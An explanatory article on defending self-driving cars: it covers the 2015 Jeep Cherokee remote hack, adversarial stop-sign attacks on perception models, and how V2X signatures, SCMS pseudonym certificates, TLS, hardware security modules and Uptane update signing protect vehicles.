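# Encryption and adversarial training as defences for autonomous vehicles

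## What can attackers target in a self-driving car, and what do the two defences do?

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle. It depends on sensors that record the road and on radio links to other vehicles, roadside equipment and the company that runs the fleet. An attacker can tamper with the sensors or the links. Cryptography protects the messages sent over those links, as well as the car's software, by keeping data secret and letting a receiver check who sent something and whether anyone changed it. Adversarial training protects the neural networks that interpret sensor data by training them on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

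Waymo, the leading US operator, had roughly 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Cars in one fleet share most of their software, so an attack that works on one will often work on the others.

### From the sensors to the brakes

As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record colour images, its lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and its radar does something similar with radio waves. A neural network called the perception model turns this data into a list of objects, signs and distances, such as a stop sign forty metres ahead and a cyclist to the right. The planner uses that list and a stored map to choose a path and a speed. A controller then converts the plan into commands for the brakes and steering.

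The planner usually works from the perception model's output, not the image itself. If the model labels the stop sign as a speed limit, the car may drive through even when the planner works correctly, unless the map or another sensor contradicts the label. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues stress that these learned components differ greatly from ordinary software. The rules in these components are implicit and come from statistics over large datasets, so nobody can find the mistake simply by reading through them.

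A self-driving car's final commands, such as those for steering and braking, travel over its internal network. In many cars this is a controller area network (CAN) bus, a shared line on which small computers, such as those for the brakes and power steering, exchange short messages. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) pointed out that automatic parking and lane keeping had opened this network to new attacks, because those features need a steering computer that accepts commands from the bus. Self-driving cars also need such a computer, because software controls all of their steering.

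### The links to the outside

Cars with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio broadcast a basic safety message about ten times a second, giving their position, speed and heading, and any nearby receiver can pick it up. The part of V2X that connects vehicles with infrastructure, called V2I, uses fixed radios beside the road, known as roadside units, which can announce a red light or a closed lane. The danger is a forged message, such as one reporting a braking car that does not exist, and there is little point in keeping the real messages secret.

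A cellular connection links the car to the operator's remote servers. The car uses it to receive trip requests and map changes and to report its condition. It can also receive over-the-air updates containing new vehicle software or new model weights, the numbers that a neural network has learned. An attacker who could forge an update could replace the perception model instead of having to fool it. Attackers can also target phone apps and web services. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, describes a study in which external applications accounted for 36.2 percent of 413 reported automotive flaws.

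Attackers can also target remote assistance, in which a person in an office helps a car out of a confusing situation. How much an attacker could gain from this link depends on how much power that person has, which varies by company. At Waymo, the car's software sends a request and an agent replies with advice, which the software can reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet that then numbered 3,000, with a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad. Tesla gives its staff more control. It told a Senate inquiry that operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, taking over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and never exceeding 10.

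By contrast, Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the same inquiry that its design allows no one, including its own staff, to control the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). These are the companies' own descriptions. If Aurora's is accurate, its trucks are protected from forged steering commands without cryptography, because they have no means of carrying out remote steering commands.

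### The Jeep takeover of 2015

In 2010, two university teams showed that messages injected into a car's CAN bus could stop the engine or affect the brakes. Critics replied that anyone close enough to do that could just as well cut a cable. The teams repeated the attack remotely a year later but did not name the car or publish the details. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek later carried out the best-known attack on a car's messages and computers, remotely hacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee and publishing how they did it.

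They got in through Uconnect, the Jeep's touch-screen entertainment unit, which had a cellular connection and was also connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one that served the brakes, transmission and power steering. One of Uconnect's services accepted commands over the cellular network without checking the sender. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, noted that an attacker had to be on the network of the mobile carrier, Sprint. But Sprint did not block traffic between its customers' devices, so Valasek could reach a Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh.

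This gave them control of the radio but not yet the car, because the unit's main processor could not send CAN messages, which were handled by a second chip. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks reverse-engineering that chip's software, then had the main processor overwrite it with a modified version that passed on whatever they sent. The chip accepted the new software without checking for a cryptographic signature.

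Their control was only partial. Ordinary messages could work the turn signals and door locks. To disable the brakes or take full control of the steering, they needed diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics and which most of a car's computers ignore above 5 to 10 miles per hour. The Jeep's brake computer also switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory orders, so a method that had worked on a Toyota Prius failed. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that the pair still cut the transmission and later the brakes in a demonstration for the magazine *Wired*, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch with its driver.

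Valasek and Miller had told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014. The company released a patch on July 16, 2015, and the *Wired* article appeared five days later. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a file the same week. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the carrier closed off access to the service on July 22 and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on July 23; Valasek and Miller date both events to July 24. NHTSA had a record of the demonstration but of no crashes or injuries. Valasek and Miller had estimated from a scan of the network that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable.

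The repair was slow. Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners, who could also download the new software or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles, or 38 percent, as dealt with at the first count in October 2015. The figure passed 98 percent only in 2017. In the meantime, Sprint's block protected the remaining cars, at least from attackers at a distance. Manufacturers understandably prefer to send updates by radio, even though that creates one more link to defend.

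### What cryptography provides

Cryptography can provide confidentiality, so that outsiders cannot read a message; integrity, so that the receiver can detect any change; and authenticity, so that the receiver can establish who sent it. Confidentiality is what most people think of as encryption, but it would have done little to protect the Jeep, because an attacker does not need to read other messages to send commands.

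A checksum, a short number computed from a message's contents, catches accidental errors but cannot ensure integrity, because anyone who knows the method can compute the right value for a false message. Some messages on the Jeep's bus had checksums, and Valasek and Miller found the method in the parking module's software. Cryptographic checks also use a secret number, the key, which a forger does not have.

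In shared-key methods, the sender and the receiver hold the same key. The sender uses it to scramble the message and to compute an authentication code that nobody without the key could produce. These methods are fast and suit large amounts of data, but it is hard to get the key to both sides and nobody else. If every car in a country used the same key for checking broadcasts, a thief could extract it from one scrapped car and impersonate any of them.

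Public-key methods avoid this by giving each party a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use that key to sign messages. A car needs this kind of check when it receives messages from strangers. The Jeep's second chip needed it too, and would have rejected the modified software if it had held the manufacturer's public key and had a rule against unsigned software. The check has to be sound, however, and a setting inside the radio's own update files could turn off their integrity check.

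A public key is only a long number, so the receiver also needs evidence of whose it is. This evidence is a certificate, a statement signed by an authority the receiver already trusts, which ties the key to certain permissions and a period of validity. For example, a roadside unit's certificate might permit it to announce lane closures, while a private car's would not.

Most secure connections combine the two approaches. The computers use public-key methods to identify each other and agree on a temporary shared key, then use that key for the rest of the connection because it is faster. TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections on the internet, works this way. Receivers also have to guard against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later with its signature intact. Senders therefore include a time or a counter in each message. May Mobility, a shuttle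 and robotaxi company, told the Senate inquiry that its system requires TLS certificates from both ends of the link and blocks expired commands.

All public-key methods rely on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, so an advance in solving one weakens every signature that depends on it.

### The altered stop sign

An attacker can also change what the sensors record without tampering with the computers. The way a neural network learns helps explain why this works. The network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A sign classifier takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each type of sign, and the highest score decides the label. Developers run labelled pictures through the network and compute a loss for each, a number that is large when the output is wrong and small when it is right. Then they compute the gradient, which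 shows how the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. They shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this over many pictures.

The attacker applies the same procedure to the picture. They hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss would change with each pixel, and shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration can be very faint. Dede and colleagues print a photograph of a school bus that a standard classifier mislabels with high confidence, and they amplify the change tenfold to make it visible.

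An attacker on the road can change only what the camera photographs, not the image itself, and the changes have to keep working as the car moves and the light shifts. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues designed an attack for these conditions in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign, as they intended, in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

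That number may not carry over to a car, because a classifier only has to name the sign in a picture it is given, while a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. Three months later, Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the same attack failed against the standard detectors of the time. Neither experiment tested a complete driving system. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a pattern of dots on the camera, so the attacker does not need to touch any sign.

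Adversarial training uses the attacker's method to train the model. During training, developers generate adversarial examples against the network, label them correctly, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on these examples as well as on the ordinary ones.

### Why a car needs both

Encrypting the link between a car's camera and its computer and signing every image would not stop an attack that uses an altered stop sign. The camera photographs the sign accurately and the signature is valid. The error occurs later, when the perception model interprets the image. Cryptography can verify that the image came from the camera, but it can't detect whether someone has altered the sign itself.

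In the Jeep attack, the false commands entered on the bus connected to the brakes, after the stage where camera images are processed. Even a flawless perception model would not have stopped them, because it cannot verify who sent a command.

Some failures get past both defences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a finding by US crash investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. That account mentions no attacker. A cryptographic signature would have verified that the bad advice came from Waymo's own staff. Every company in the senator's inquiry had given assurances that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

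The two defences depend on each other in one place, the model's weights. Adversarial training is wasted if an attacker can replace the weights with a forged update, which a signature check prevents. Keeping the weights secret also helps, because an attacker who has them can compute the gradient directly (a white-box attack). An attacker without them has to probe the model by trial and error or practise on a substitute (a black-box attack). Encrypting updates makes the weights harder to steal in transit, though it may do little against someone who buys a car and reads them from its memory.

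## How are messages between vehicles and roadside equipment secured?

Senders sign most of these messages but do not encrypt them. A roadside unit at a traffic light has to send messages that every approaching car can read, including cars it has never exchanged data with. If the operator encrypted these messages, every car would need the key, and an attacker could get it by buying a car.

Anyone nearby can listen to messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. In Europe, these messages travel as simple Wi-Fi packets, and *All Cars Are Broadcasting* (Misell, 2026) points out that anyone with an ESP32, a cheap hobbyist chip, can receive them and send their own. A digital signature lets a car tell a real roadside unit's message from a hobbyist's.

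Encryption is for messages with a single intended recipient. Cars encrypt their requests for new certificates, and the issuing authority encrypts the certificates it sends back. Cars also encrypt reports about vehicles that seem to be sending false data. A roadside unit's certificate can include a second public key, which cars use to encrypt private data they send to that unit. The servers of road agencies and carmakers can use TLS to protect the traffic data they exchange.

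### What a signed message contains

IEEE 1609.2, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets the format for secured messages. For example, when a roadside unit announces the state of a traffic light, its payload is a signal phase and timing message, which lists the lanes that have a green light and when that will change. The unit adds a header containing the time, the place and a number for the type of application. It then signs the payload and header and attaches either its certificate or an 8-byte digest, a number computed from the certificate to identify it.

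Besides setting the unit's permissions and period of validity, the certificate can restrict it to a geographic area.

A basic safety message has the same structure, but the car signs it with the key for a pseudonym certificate, which shows that the car is authorised without identifying it. Roadside units don't need privacy, so they use ordinary certificates.

Both use ECDSA P-256, a signature scheme that works with points on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Everyone starts from the same public point, G. The private key is a large whole number, a, and the public key is the point A = aG, which means G added to itself a times using the curve's rule for addition. Computing A from a is quick, but the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work backwards from A to a.

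Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, give the size of each part of a signed basic safety message:

| Part | With full certificate (bytes) | With digest (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Header and encoding | 28 | 28 |
| Basic safety message | 39 | 39 |
| Signature | 64 | 64 |
| Certificate or digest | 170 | 8 |
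| Total | 301 | 139 |

Under US rules, a car includes its full certificate in every fifth message and a digest of the certificate in the other four. This saves a lot of radio capacity, but a receiver that has just come into range may have to wait up to half a second for the certificate before it can check the car's messages.

The signature covers the certificate as well as the message. Otherwise an attacker could copy another car's public key, obtain a certificate for it in their own name, and attach that certificate to messages the other car had signed. In *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) consider this a minor threat to basic safety messages but a more serious one for some other uses of the same certificates.

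### What the receiver checks

Suppose a car receives the traffic-light message. Implementations can differ in the order of their checks, but a sensible one is:

1. Find the certificate. If the message contains only a digest, the car looks for a matching certificate among those it has already received.
2. Trace the certificate back to a root authority that the car trusts, by verifying the signature on each certificate in the chain. The car can store the result, so it has to do this only once per certificate.
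3. Confirm that the certificate is within its dates and area, and that no authority has revoked it.
4. Confirm that the certificate's permissions cover traffic-light timings.
5. Check the time and place in the header. An old time suggests a replay, and so does a location far from the receiver.
6. Verify the signature on the message itself, using the public key in the certificate.

A message can pass all six checks and still be false, for example if the sending car has a faulty sensor or its owner has tampered with it.

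### A busy junction in numbers

If 100 cars are in range and each sends ten messages a second, a receiver has to verify 1,000 signatures every second, or one per millisecond. New certificates add very little to this work, because if each car switches to a new one every five minutes, the receiver gets an average of one new certificate every three seconds.

One in five messages is 301 bytes and the rest are 139, so the average is 171 bytes. Together, the 100 cars send about 171,000 bytes, or 1.4 megabits, a second. The basic safety messages themselves make up less than a quarter of that, and the rest is headers, signatures and certificates.

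The radio channel is likely to be a tighter limit than the processor. Abrar and colleagues simulated a four-way junction and measured the share of cars' messages that reached a roadside unit, with a target of 90 percent. With a clear line of sight, ECDSA-signed messages met the target at densities of up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, but not at 40. When buildings blocked the line of sight, they missed it at every density, even 10 vehicles per kilometre. The simulation left out repeat transmissions, which the US radio profile allows, so real equipment may do better. The result is still a concern because cameras and lidar cannot see a car approaching from behind a building.

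A related standard, IEEE 1609.3, also limits messages to 1,400 bytes by default, according to *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (Chen, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). ECDSA messages fit easily, but most post-quantum signatures are far too large.

### Who issues the certificates

The US design is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which a group of carmakers developed with the Department of Transportation. It aims to let receivers reject messages from a hacked car while keeping cars hard to track. These aims conflict because rejecting a car's messages requires some way to single it out, but a car that broadcast its position ten times a second under one permanent certificate would be very easy to track.

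Root certificate authorities are at the top of the hierarchy and stay offline most of the time. They certify intermediate authorities, which certify the authorities that deal with vehicles and roadside units. A separate group of electors votes to add or remove a root, so the system can replace one whose private key an attacker has stolen.

A new car first receives an enrolment certificate, which Brecht and colleagues compare to a passport. The car uses this certificate to request pseudonym certificates and does not attach it to broadcasts. A vehicle that must identify itself, such as one permitted to enter a closed road, also has an identification certificate.

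Separate organisations are supposed to run the different parts of the system, so that no single office can track a car:

| Office | What it does | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | Hides the car's network address when passing on its requests | What the requests contain |
| Registration authority | Checks the enrolment certificate and orders pseudonym certificates for the car | What the finished certificates look like |
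| Pseudonym certificate authority | Creates the pseudonym certificates | Which car receives them, or which ones go to the same car |
| Two linkage authorities | Each supply half of a number that makes revocation possible | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | Investigates reports and revokes cars | Which enrolment certificate belongs to the car |

The registration authority also shuffles the orders from many cars before passing them on. In the trial version, it waited until it had 10,000 orders or a day's worth, whichever came first. At least two offices would have to work together to learn anything useful for tracking. That protection depends on the offices being independent, which the cryptography cannot guarantee.

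### Supplying and rotating pseudonyms

In an early US trial, each certificate was valid for one specific five-minute period, so a car needed 105,120 certificates a year. A car that could rarely connect might have needed three years' worth. More than 95 percent would have gone unused, since cars spend most of the day parked.

The SCMS instead uses a model from a European industry group, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium. A car gets at least 20 certificates for each week, all valid for the whole week, and can store enough for one to three years. It might switch certificates every five minutes, or use one for the first few minutes of a trip and another for the rest. Twenty a week is about 1,000 a year, so a full system with 300 million vehicles would issue about 300 billion certificates a year.

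Having 20 valid certificates at once creates a risk of Sybil attacks, in which someone extracts the keys from one car and pretends to be 20 cars, perhaps to fake a traffic jam.

Three years' supply is more than 3,000 certificates, each with its own key pair. Creating all of these keys in the car and uploading them would be slow, so the SCMS uses a shortcut called butterfly keys:

- The car picks one private number, a, and sends the registration authority the public point A = aG. It also sends a function, f, that produces a different random-looking number for each certificate.
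- For certificate number i, the registration authority computes a new public key, A + f(i)G. The matching private key is a + f(i), and only the car can compute it, because only the car has a.
- The registration authority would recognise that public key if it saw it on the road. The pseudonym certificate authority therefore picks another random number, c, and puts A + f(i)G + cG in the certificate.
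- The pseudonym certificate authority encrypts c and the certificate so that only the car can read them. The car's final private key is a + f(i) + c.

A car can get years' worth of certificates with a single short request. The method relies on elliptic-curve arithmetic, so replacing the curves would also mean redesigning how cars get their certificates.

Pseudonyms provide only limited privacy. An eavesdropper who records messages in two distant places should not be able to tell that they came from the same car. But someone who can hear every message along a route can track the car by its reported positions, whatever certificates it uses. An eavesdropper may also be able to recognise a car's radio by small quirks in its signal.

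### Revoking a car

In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a hacked car reports its position as three metres to the left of its true position. Oncoming cars seem to be heading for a collision, so they warn their drivers. The cars also save the suspicious messages and send them to the misbehaviour authority in encrypted reports.

The misbehaviour authority sees only pseudonyms, so it asks the pseudonym certificate authority and one linkage authority whether several reports concern the same car. If it decides to revoke the car, the pseudonym certificate authority looks up the request for the car's pseudonym certificate. The registration authority uses that request to find the car's enrolment certificate and blocks the car from getting more pseudonyms, without revealing the enrolment certificate to the misbehaviour authority.

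The car may still have thousands of unused certificates, and listing them all would take a lot of space. To avoid this, each linkage authority starts with a secret random number, called a seed, for every car. Each week it computes a new seed from the previous one with a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards but practically impossible to reverse:

seed for week i = H(authority's ID, seed for week i − 1)

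Each of the two linkage authorities uses its seed for the week to derive one number for each of that week's certificates. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the two authorities' numbers into a linkage value and puts it in the certificate. To revoke the car, the misbehaviour authority gets the current seed from each linkage authority and publishes both on a revocation list. Other cars can then compute the linkage values for this week and every later week, and reject any message whose certificate contains one of them. They cannot compute the values for earlier weeks, so the car's past trips stay private.

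One entry takes up about 40 bytes and can cancel three years of certificates. Identifying 3,000 certificates individually, at 8 bytes each, would take 24,000 bytes.

The list could still outgrow a car's storage. The design assumes that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. If authorities revoked one in a thousand of 250 million vehicles, the list would have 250,000 entries. Brecht and colleagues suggest labelling entries by place or severity so that cars can keep the most relevant ones, but that part of the design was unfinished in 2018.

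The list also has to reach the cars, and until it does, they keep accepting the hacked car's messages. One proposal is for cars to pass the list to one another as they drive by. In a simulation, this covered the area of Zurich within a few hours from a single roadside unit. The U.S. Department of Transportation's training material *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* names regular internet access, which cars need to get new certificates, as one of the main challenges. Another is working out which devices to revoke.

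A simpler option is to give cars only a short supply of certificates and refuse to renew them for a car that misbehaves. Other cars would then need no revocation list, but every car would have to connect often.

### The European system

Europe's equivalent is the C-ITS (cooperative intelligent transport systems) Credential Management System. The two systems are becoming more similar technically. The European certificate format now follows IEEE 1609.2, and Chen and colleagues note that the European rules for requesting certificates have added butterfly keys.

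They differ more in who is in charge. The EU has a single certificate policy that outside auditors can use to check authorities, and a single list of trusted root authorities. The United States and Canada had no commonly accepted policy in July 2025, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from 5GAA, an industry association of carmakers and telecoms companies. Several providers had written their own. If a car and a roadside unit get their certificates from providers that do not trust each other's root authorities, the car has to ignore the unit's messages, even though both are working correctly.

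SCMS Manager, an American company, publishes a list of trusted roots. 5GAA has drafted a common policy under which three of five electors would have to sign any change to the list.

A central list of root authorities is only as trustworthy as the process for adding them. Misell advertised the talk partly as a guide to getting your own root authority onto the EU's list.

### How much of this is in use in 2026

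China appears to be furthest along in deployment. It had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*. In the first half of the year, 344,000 new passenger cars there, 4 percent of the market, came with C-V2X, a form of V2X radio that developed out of mobile-phone standards. The national standards are only recommendations, and some carmakers have not wanted to pay for a feature that attracts fewer buyers than a big screen.

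A draft Chinese standard from July 2026 would require C-V2X in new commercial buses and trucks starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028.

The United States proposed a mandate for light vehicles in January 2017 but never adopted it. The government's current plan, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), is not binding. Early US equipment used DSRC, a radio technology related to Wi-Fi, and the FCC's *Second Report and Order* of 2024 set technical rules for moving to C-V2X. The two kinds of radio cannot communicate with each other, although both can carry the same signed messages.

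US projects are still small. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* describes a $19.6 million grant to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units in Maricopa County, Arizona, to about 400 buses, emergency vehicles and trucks. Verizon's *V2X the opportunity is now* cites an estimate that 330,000 American junctions with traffic lights should have roadside units, though Verizon has a commercial interest in that number. Several projects give priority at traffic lights to particular vehicles, such as snowploughs on five routes around Salt Lake City. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* reports that one scheme for school buses cut their stops by 40 percent.

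### Do robotaxis depend on it?

Commercial robotaxis almost certainly do not depend on V2I, at least in the United States. Too few American traffic lights have roadside units for a car to serve a whole city if it relied on radio messages to detect red lights. According to *Waymo explains AI behind 200M driverless miles* (Daws, 2026), Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, and they combine data from several kinds of onboard sensors.

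Some carmakers want future self-driving cars to get more help from roadside equipment. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) describes demonstrations by Nissan, Subaru and Toyota in October 2026. Roadside equipment covers 60 square kilometres of Beijing's Yizhuang district, where test vehicles have driven more than 13 million kilometres. Even so, Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University professor who helps lead China's national programme, said in October 2026 that production cars would first receive roadside data through apps and dashboard screens. Connecting the data to the cars' driving systems was planned for 2027.

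Letting vehicles act on messages automatically would undermine an assumption behind the American security design. Brecht and colleagues report a risk assessment that found that hacking the Security Credential Management System would not directly endanger lives, because the messages would only trigger warnings to a human driver. A forged message could do much more harm if the car brakes automatically in response. 5GAA's draft policy does not authorise the use of its certificates where that "could lead directly to death, personal injury or severe environmental damage". Read literally, this seems to rule out letting a roadside message alone determine whether a driverless car enters a junction.

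## How are the vehicle's links to the cloud encrypted?

Vehicles usually encrypt their links to the cloud with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. A roadside unit broadcasts to unknown receivers, but a robotaxi and its operator's servers belong to the same company, which can give them certificates before the car leaves the depot. They can therefore encrypt everything they exchange.

| What crosses the link | Direction | What it needs most |
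|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (position, speed, faults) | From the car | Secrecy, because it shows where passengers go |
| Map changes | To the car | Authenticity |
| Ride commands, such as a new destination or unlocking the doors | To the car | Authenticity, including protection against replay |
| Video and audio for remote assistance | From the car | Low delay, then secrecy |
| Advice from remote assistance | To the car | Authenticity and low delay |
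| Software and model weights | To the car | Authenticity, plus secrecy for the weights |

Delay hardly matters for updates, which can download overnight. S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) notes that most vehicles receive only occasional updates after manufacture, to maps, infotainment or the cellular unit. A robotaxi operator also replaces the software that drives the car.

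### A TLS connection, step by step

Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current version, a minor revision from May 2026 of a 2018 standard. Suppose a robotaxi connects to its operator's server, and both use an elliptic curve with a public point G, as in ECDSA:

1. The car picks a secret random number, x, and sends the point xG. It also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports.
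2. The server picks its own secret number, y, and sends back yG. The car computes x(yG) and the server computes y(xG), which are the same point, xyG. Both derive encryption keys from it and encrypt the rest of the conversation.
3. The server sends its certificate and asks for the car's. It signs a hash of all the messages so far with its private key, then adds an authentication code computed with the new shared keys.
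4. The car checks the certificate, the signature and the code. It replies with its own certificate, signature and code, and the server checks those.
5. Both switch to a new set of keys for the actual data, with a different key for each direction.

If x were 3 and y were 5, both sides would compute 15G. In practice, x and y are so large that an eavesdropper who sees xG and yG has no practical way to compute xyG.

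The key exchange alone does not identify who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could substitute their own points and set up one secret connection with the car and another with the server. The signatures in steps 3 and 4 prevent this because each covers the whole handshake. If someone replaces a point or deletes the strongest encryption methods from the car's list, the car and the server hold different records of the handshake and the signature check fails.

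The keys depend on those records as well as on the shared point. In simplified form:

handshake keys = KDF(xyG, hash of the messages in steps 1 and 2)

data keys = KDF(xyG, hash of the messages in steps 1 to 3)

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a shared secret into several independent keys.

After the handshake, each side splits its data into records, then encrypts each one and adds an authentication code. The code depends on the record's position in the sequence, so the receiver can detect dropped, repeated or reordered records. TLS does not hide how much data a car sends, although the sender can add padding. An eavesdropper might therefore guess from a burst of video that a car has asked for help.

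On the web, usually only the server presents a certificate, and TLS makes the client's optional. A fleet needs certificates from both the server and the cars, because otherwise anyone who found the server's address could pose as a car and send false reports. TLS also lets each application decide what a certificate's owner may do, so the operator's own software has to stop one car from filing reports as another. Mistakes in such access rules can expose cars through a company's web portal, however good the encryption is.

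### Why old recordings stay secret

Forward secrecy means that an attacker who records a robotaxi's encrypted traffic for a year and then steals the server's private key still cannot read the recordings. This is because the server used that key only for signatures. The data keys came from x and y, which both sides deleted, and Rescorla's revision forbids reusing those values for a second connection.

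Earlier versions of TLS also allowed the client to pick a secret and encrypt it with the server's public key. Anyone who later stole the server's private key could decrypt every recorded connection made this way.

Forward secrecy protects only past sessions, so the thief can still impersonate the server until the operator revokes its certificate. Forward secrecy also fails if someone learns to compute x from xG, since the recordings contain xG. This risk is the main reason to adopt post-quantum key exchange early.

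### How much delay the handshake adds

The car has to wait one round trip for the TLS handshake before it can send any data. At Waymo's 150 milliseconds each way, a handshake with one of its American centres would take about 300 milliseconds. Motional, another robotaxi company, gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey figures of 300 milliseconds from the car and 80 back, for a total of 380. May Mobility's delay is typically 100 to 140 milliseconds each way, but its worst case is 500, at which the handshake would take a full second. These delays include the trip to a person's screen, so a handshake with a nearby server should be quicker, but TLS usually runs over TCP, which first needs a round trip of its own.

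Waymo aims for collision alerts to reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds. That leaves no time for a handshake, so a car keeps its connections open. Encrypting a record on an open connection adds far less delay than sending it across the network.

Connections still break, for example in tunnels. The server can prepare for this by giving the car a ticket linked to a secret from their first handshake. The car presents the ticket when it reconnects, and both sides skip the certificates and signatures. This saves data and computation but still takes a round trip. If they also exchange new values of xG and yG, they keep forward secrecy.

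TLS has a faster option, in which the client sends data along with the ticket instead of waiting for the server to reply. Rescorla warns that this early data may lack forward secrecy and that an attacker can replay it in another connection. Those risks may be acceptable for a routine position report, but early data would be a bad way for a passenger's phone to send the command to unlock the doors.

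### Where the car keeps its keys

The car has to store its private key, and the standard place is a hardware security module (HSM), which Bosch's *Well protected* describes as a protected area inside a microcontroller. According to the engineering company Embitel, the HSM runs separately from the main processor. During a handshake, the main processor sends the HSM a hash to sign and gets back a signature, without ever handling the private key.

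An attacker who takes over the main processor can request signatures too, so they can pose as the car for as long as they stay in control. But they can't copy the key and use it later from a laptop.

The strength of this protection varies. Embitel reports that cheaper control units often use a simpler design, the Secure Hardware Extension. According to *Comprehensive Guide to HSM* (2025), that design protects keys from malicious software, but its specification does not require resistance to physical tampering. This matters for robotaxis, which are often on the street with nobody inside. If every car has its own key, a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that car.

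The HSM also supports secure boot, which checks the software each time one of the car's computers starts. Cognizant Mobility, an automotive engineering company, describes how manufacturers put a public key into the hardware of each control unit before delivery and keep the private key in a central system. When the unit starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the boot loader, the first program to run. The boot loader then checks the operating system, which checks the driving software, and any program that fails its check does not run.

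Secure boot cannot stop an attacker from using a bug to take over a genuine program while it is running. An old version with a known bug still has a valid signature, so the computer needs a record of the oldest version it is allowed to run.

### Why updates need their own signatures

TLS lets a car verify that an update came from the operator's server and was not changed in transit. But an attacker who has broken into that server can send the car their own software over a connection that passes both checks.

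An obvious remedy is to sign the update file itself, but then the company has to protect the signing key. According to slides from Uptane (2019), a project on securing vehicle updates, the key tends to end up on the update server or on the machines that build the software. Anyone who can use it there can install any software they like on every car.

Keeping the signing key offline would be more secure. But manufacturers want to choose updates for each vehicle according to what it already has installed, and retrieving an offline key for every car would be impractical. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018) argued in *Uptane* that the need to tailor updates had pushed manufacturers towards systems that sign with a key stored on the server.

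Uptane resolves the conflict by splitting the work between two servers:

- The Image repository holds the software files, called images, and signed descriptions of them. People control it, change it fairly rarely, and can keep its most important keys offline.
- The Director repository decides which car installs which image. It runs automatically and signs instructions on demand, so some of its keys have to be online.

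A car installs an image only if both repositories have signed matching descriptions of it.

Each repository also divides its signing among four roles. Uptane's deployment guide suggests how many keys each role on the Image repository should have:

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | 3 of 4 |
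| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the Targets files | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | A notice of whether anything is new | 1 of 2 |

The Director's root keys should also be kept offline, and signing should require five of the eight. Its other roles can use one online key each, because an intruder who got into the server could use any extra keys stored there too.

### What the car checks before installing

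Under Uptane's standard, an update goes roughly like this:

1. The car's main update computer sends the Director a signed list of the software on each of the car's computers.
2. The Director compares the list with its own inventory, chooses the images, and signs an instruction that names each image and the computer that should install it.
3. The car checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates on the Director's files, then does the same for the Image repository's.
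4. It confirms that the two repositories agree on each image's size and hash.
5. It downloads the image, computes the hash and compares it with the signed one.
6. It installs the image at a safe moment, such as when the car is parked, and reports the result.

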